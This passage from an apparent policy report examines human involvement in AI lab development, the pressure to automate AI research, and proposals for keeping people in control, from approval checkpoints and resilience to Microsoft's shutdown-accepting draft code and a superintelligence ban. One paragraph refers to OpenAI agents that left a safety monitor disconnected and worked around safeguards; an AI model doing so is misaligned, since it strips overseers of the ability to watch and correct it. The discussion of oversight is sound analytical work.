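#### How much people still do at AI laboratories

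Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and concludes that humans remain involved even as parts of the work are automated.

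The 88 percent figure measures participation, not oversight. An engineer who tells an agent what to build has steered it even if she never looks at the result, and a change that nobody steered might still get a careful review. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review AI-generated code at Google, but a review can mean anything from an hour's study to one click.

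Most of this participation is probably a natural bottleneck, which would shrink as models improve without anyone deciding to remove it. AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent. If the share of changes that need a person fell by half, to 44 percent, while the number of changes grew tenfold, people would take part in five times as many changes as before. A rule based on the share of work that people do would therefore either require much more human work or be easy to satisfy superficially. A rule that covers only particular decisions, such as loosening a monitor, avoids both problems.

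#### The pressure to remove the human step

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account is compatible with the October report if AI is improving the models without yet making the whole research process much faster. But it gives Google a reason to hand more of the work to AI.

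Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that the company says it will never fully drop human oversight. Google could keep that promise with very little oversight. Its releases came about twelve days apart on average, so a two-week review of each model would have had to overlap with the next review or delay it.

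OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI says humans are still central. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. If those agents ran around the clock, an hour's wait for one person's approval would delay about $960 worth of work. A manager who sees that cost several times a day will be tempted to let the agents continue without approval.

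Experts disagree about where this leads. *When AI Builds AI*, an account of an expert workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect fully automated research that would leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others expect a mundane extension of existing tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), argues that the usual capability benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone, and proposes ways to track it and whether oversight keeps pace. Such measurements would help show when a natural bottleneck had disappeared and only a rule kept people involved.

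Some scientists already want such a rule. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites an international call for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, but notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The five tests suggest that reviewers would need test results that the model did not produce or select, enough time to study them, and a way to keep the training run from starting. A few reviewers should also work for someone other than the company, because employees who own its shares may lose money if they refuse approval.

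AI laboratories can sometimes delay training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused advanced training to establish alignment benchmarks, and that its new controls raise computing overhead by 20 percent during development. However, a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees want developers to be able to slow down together, but did not specify when they should do so.

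### Where rival proposals would place people

Catalini and colleagues recommend a "sandwich" with people at both ends of the work, setting the intent and verifying the results. It doesn't reserve a fixed list of tasks for people. They use "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that machines can do cheaply but that is too expensive for people to check. For such work, they recommend liability and making verification cheaper, partly by treating reliable records as public goods.

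This approach is more flexible than a reservation and suits ordinary claims and payments well. It is weakest when the danger comes from a government, because liability can't restrain a ruler who controls the courts. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight keeps AI aligned with what people want only until the gap between what AI can do and what people can check becomes too wide. After that, alignment decays unless the overseers become more effective. For an AI laboratory, naming three people to approve every training run for the next ten years would therefore not be enough.

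Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would place people throughout society's institutions instead of at a few checkpoints. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to depend less on how fast its capabilities improve than on how fast people and organisations can change. They want to reform institutions and build resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it), which they consider the most neglected defence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a growing share of human jobs would consist of controlling AI.

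Unlike a checkpoint, resilience can work even if everyone misses the original mistake. A hospital with good backups can recover from a destructive agent whether or not an employee approved its command. Resilience helps least with the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as a nuclear launch, so the two approaches suit different rows of the table. The main disagreement is about how quickly organisations will change. If they change slowly, natural bottlenecks will leave years to reform them, and few tasks need to be reserved for people now. The software company that He and colleagues studied cut its human reviews substantially in about a year, which suggests that some organisations change quickly when competition rewards it, though hospitals and courts may be slower.

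Microsoft wants people to keep the power to stop its AI models. In *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company's draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The Next Web reported in October that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

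An agent that followed the draft code would have left OpenAI's monitor connected and reported that it could not match the reference version. But the OpenAI agents had considered the safeguards and still misread their instructions, so a rule inside the model needs to be backed by permissions outside it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027. Unlike a duty to approve, a power to interrupt doesn't slow work down while the model behaves well, but it protects people only if someone notices the problem in time. It therefore suits long tasks with reversible steps, but not a single irreversible transfer.

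Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, want the human decision to come before anyone builds such a system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason reported in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

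The third and fourth tests supply the best argument for such a ban. If people could neither judge what a superintelligent system was doing nor stop it, every later checkpoint would be ineffective, and their last real chance to refuse would be before the system was built. An inspector may also find it easier to detect a very large computing centre than to tell whether reviewers are paying attention. The argument is weaker if people can supervise such a system with the help of simpler AI or formal proofs.

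A ban would also give up whatever benefits the forbidden systems could bring, and a national ban would not stop development abroad. A broad list of precursor traits could also cover models that people already use, a problem raised by Reason's headline. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That would be closer to the scientists' red line, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much an AI can help its developers before it counts as improving itself. AI already writes most of the new code at Google, so a strict limit would stop much of the current work there, though a lenient one might have no effect.
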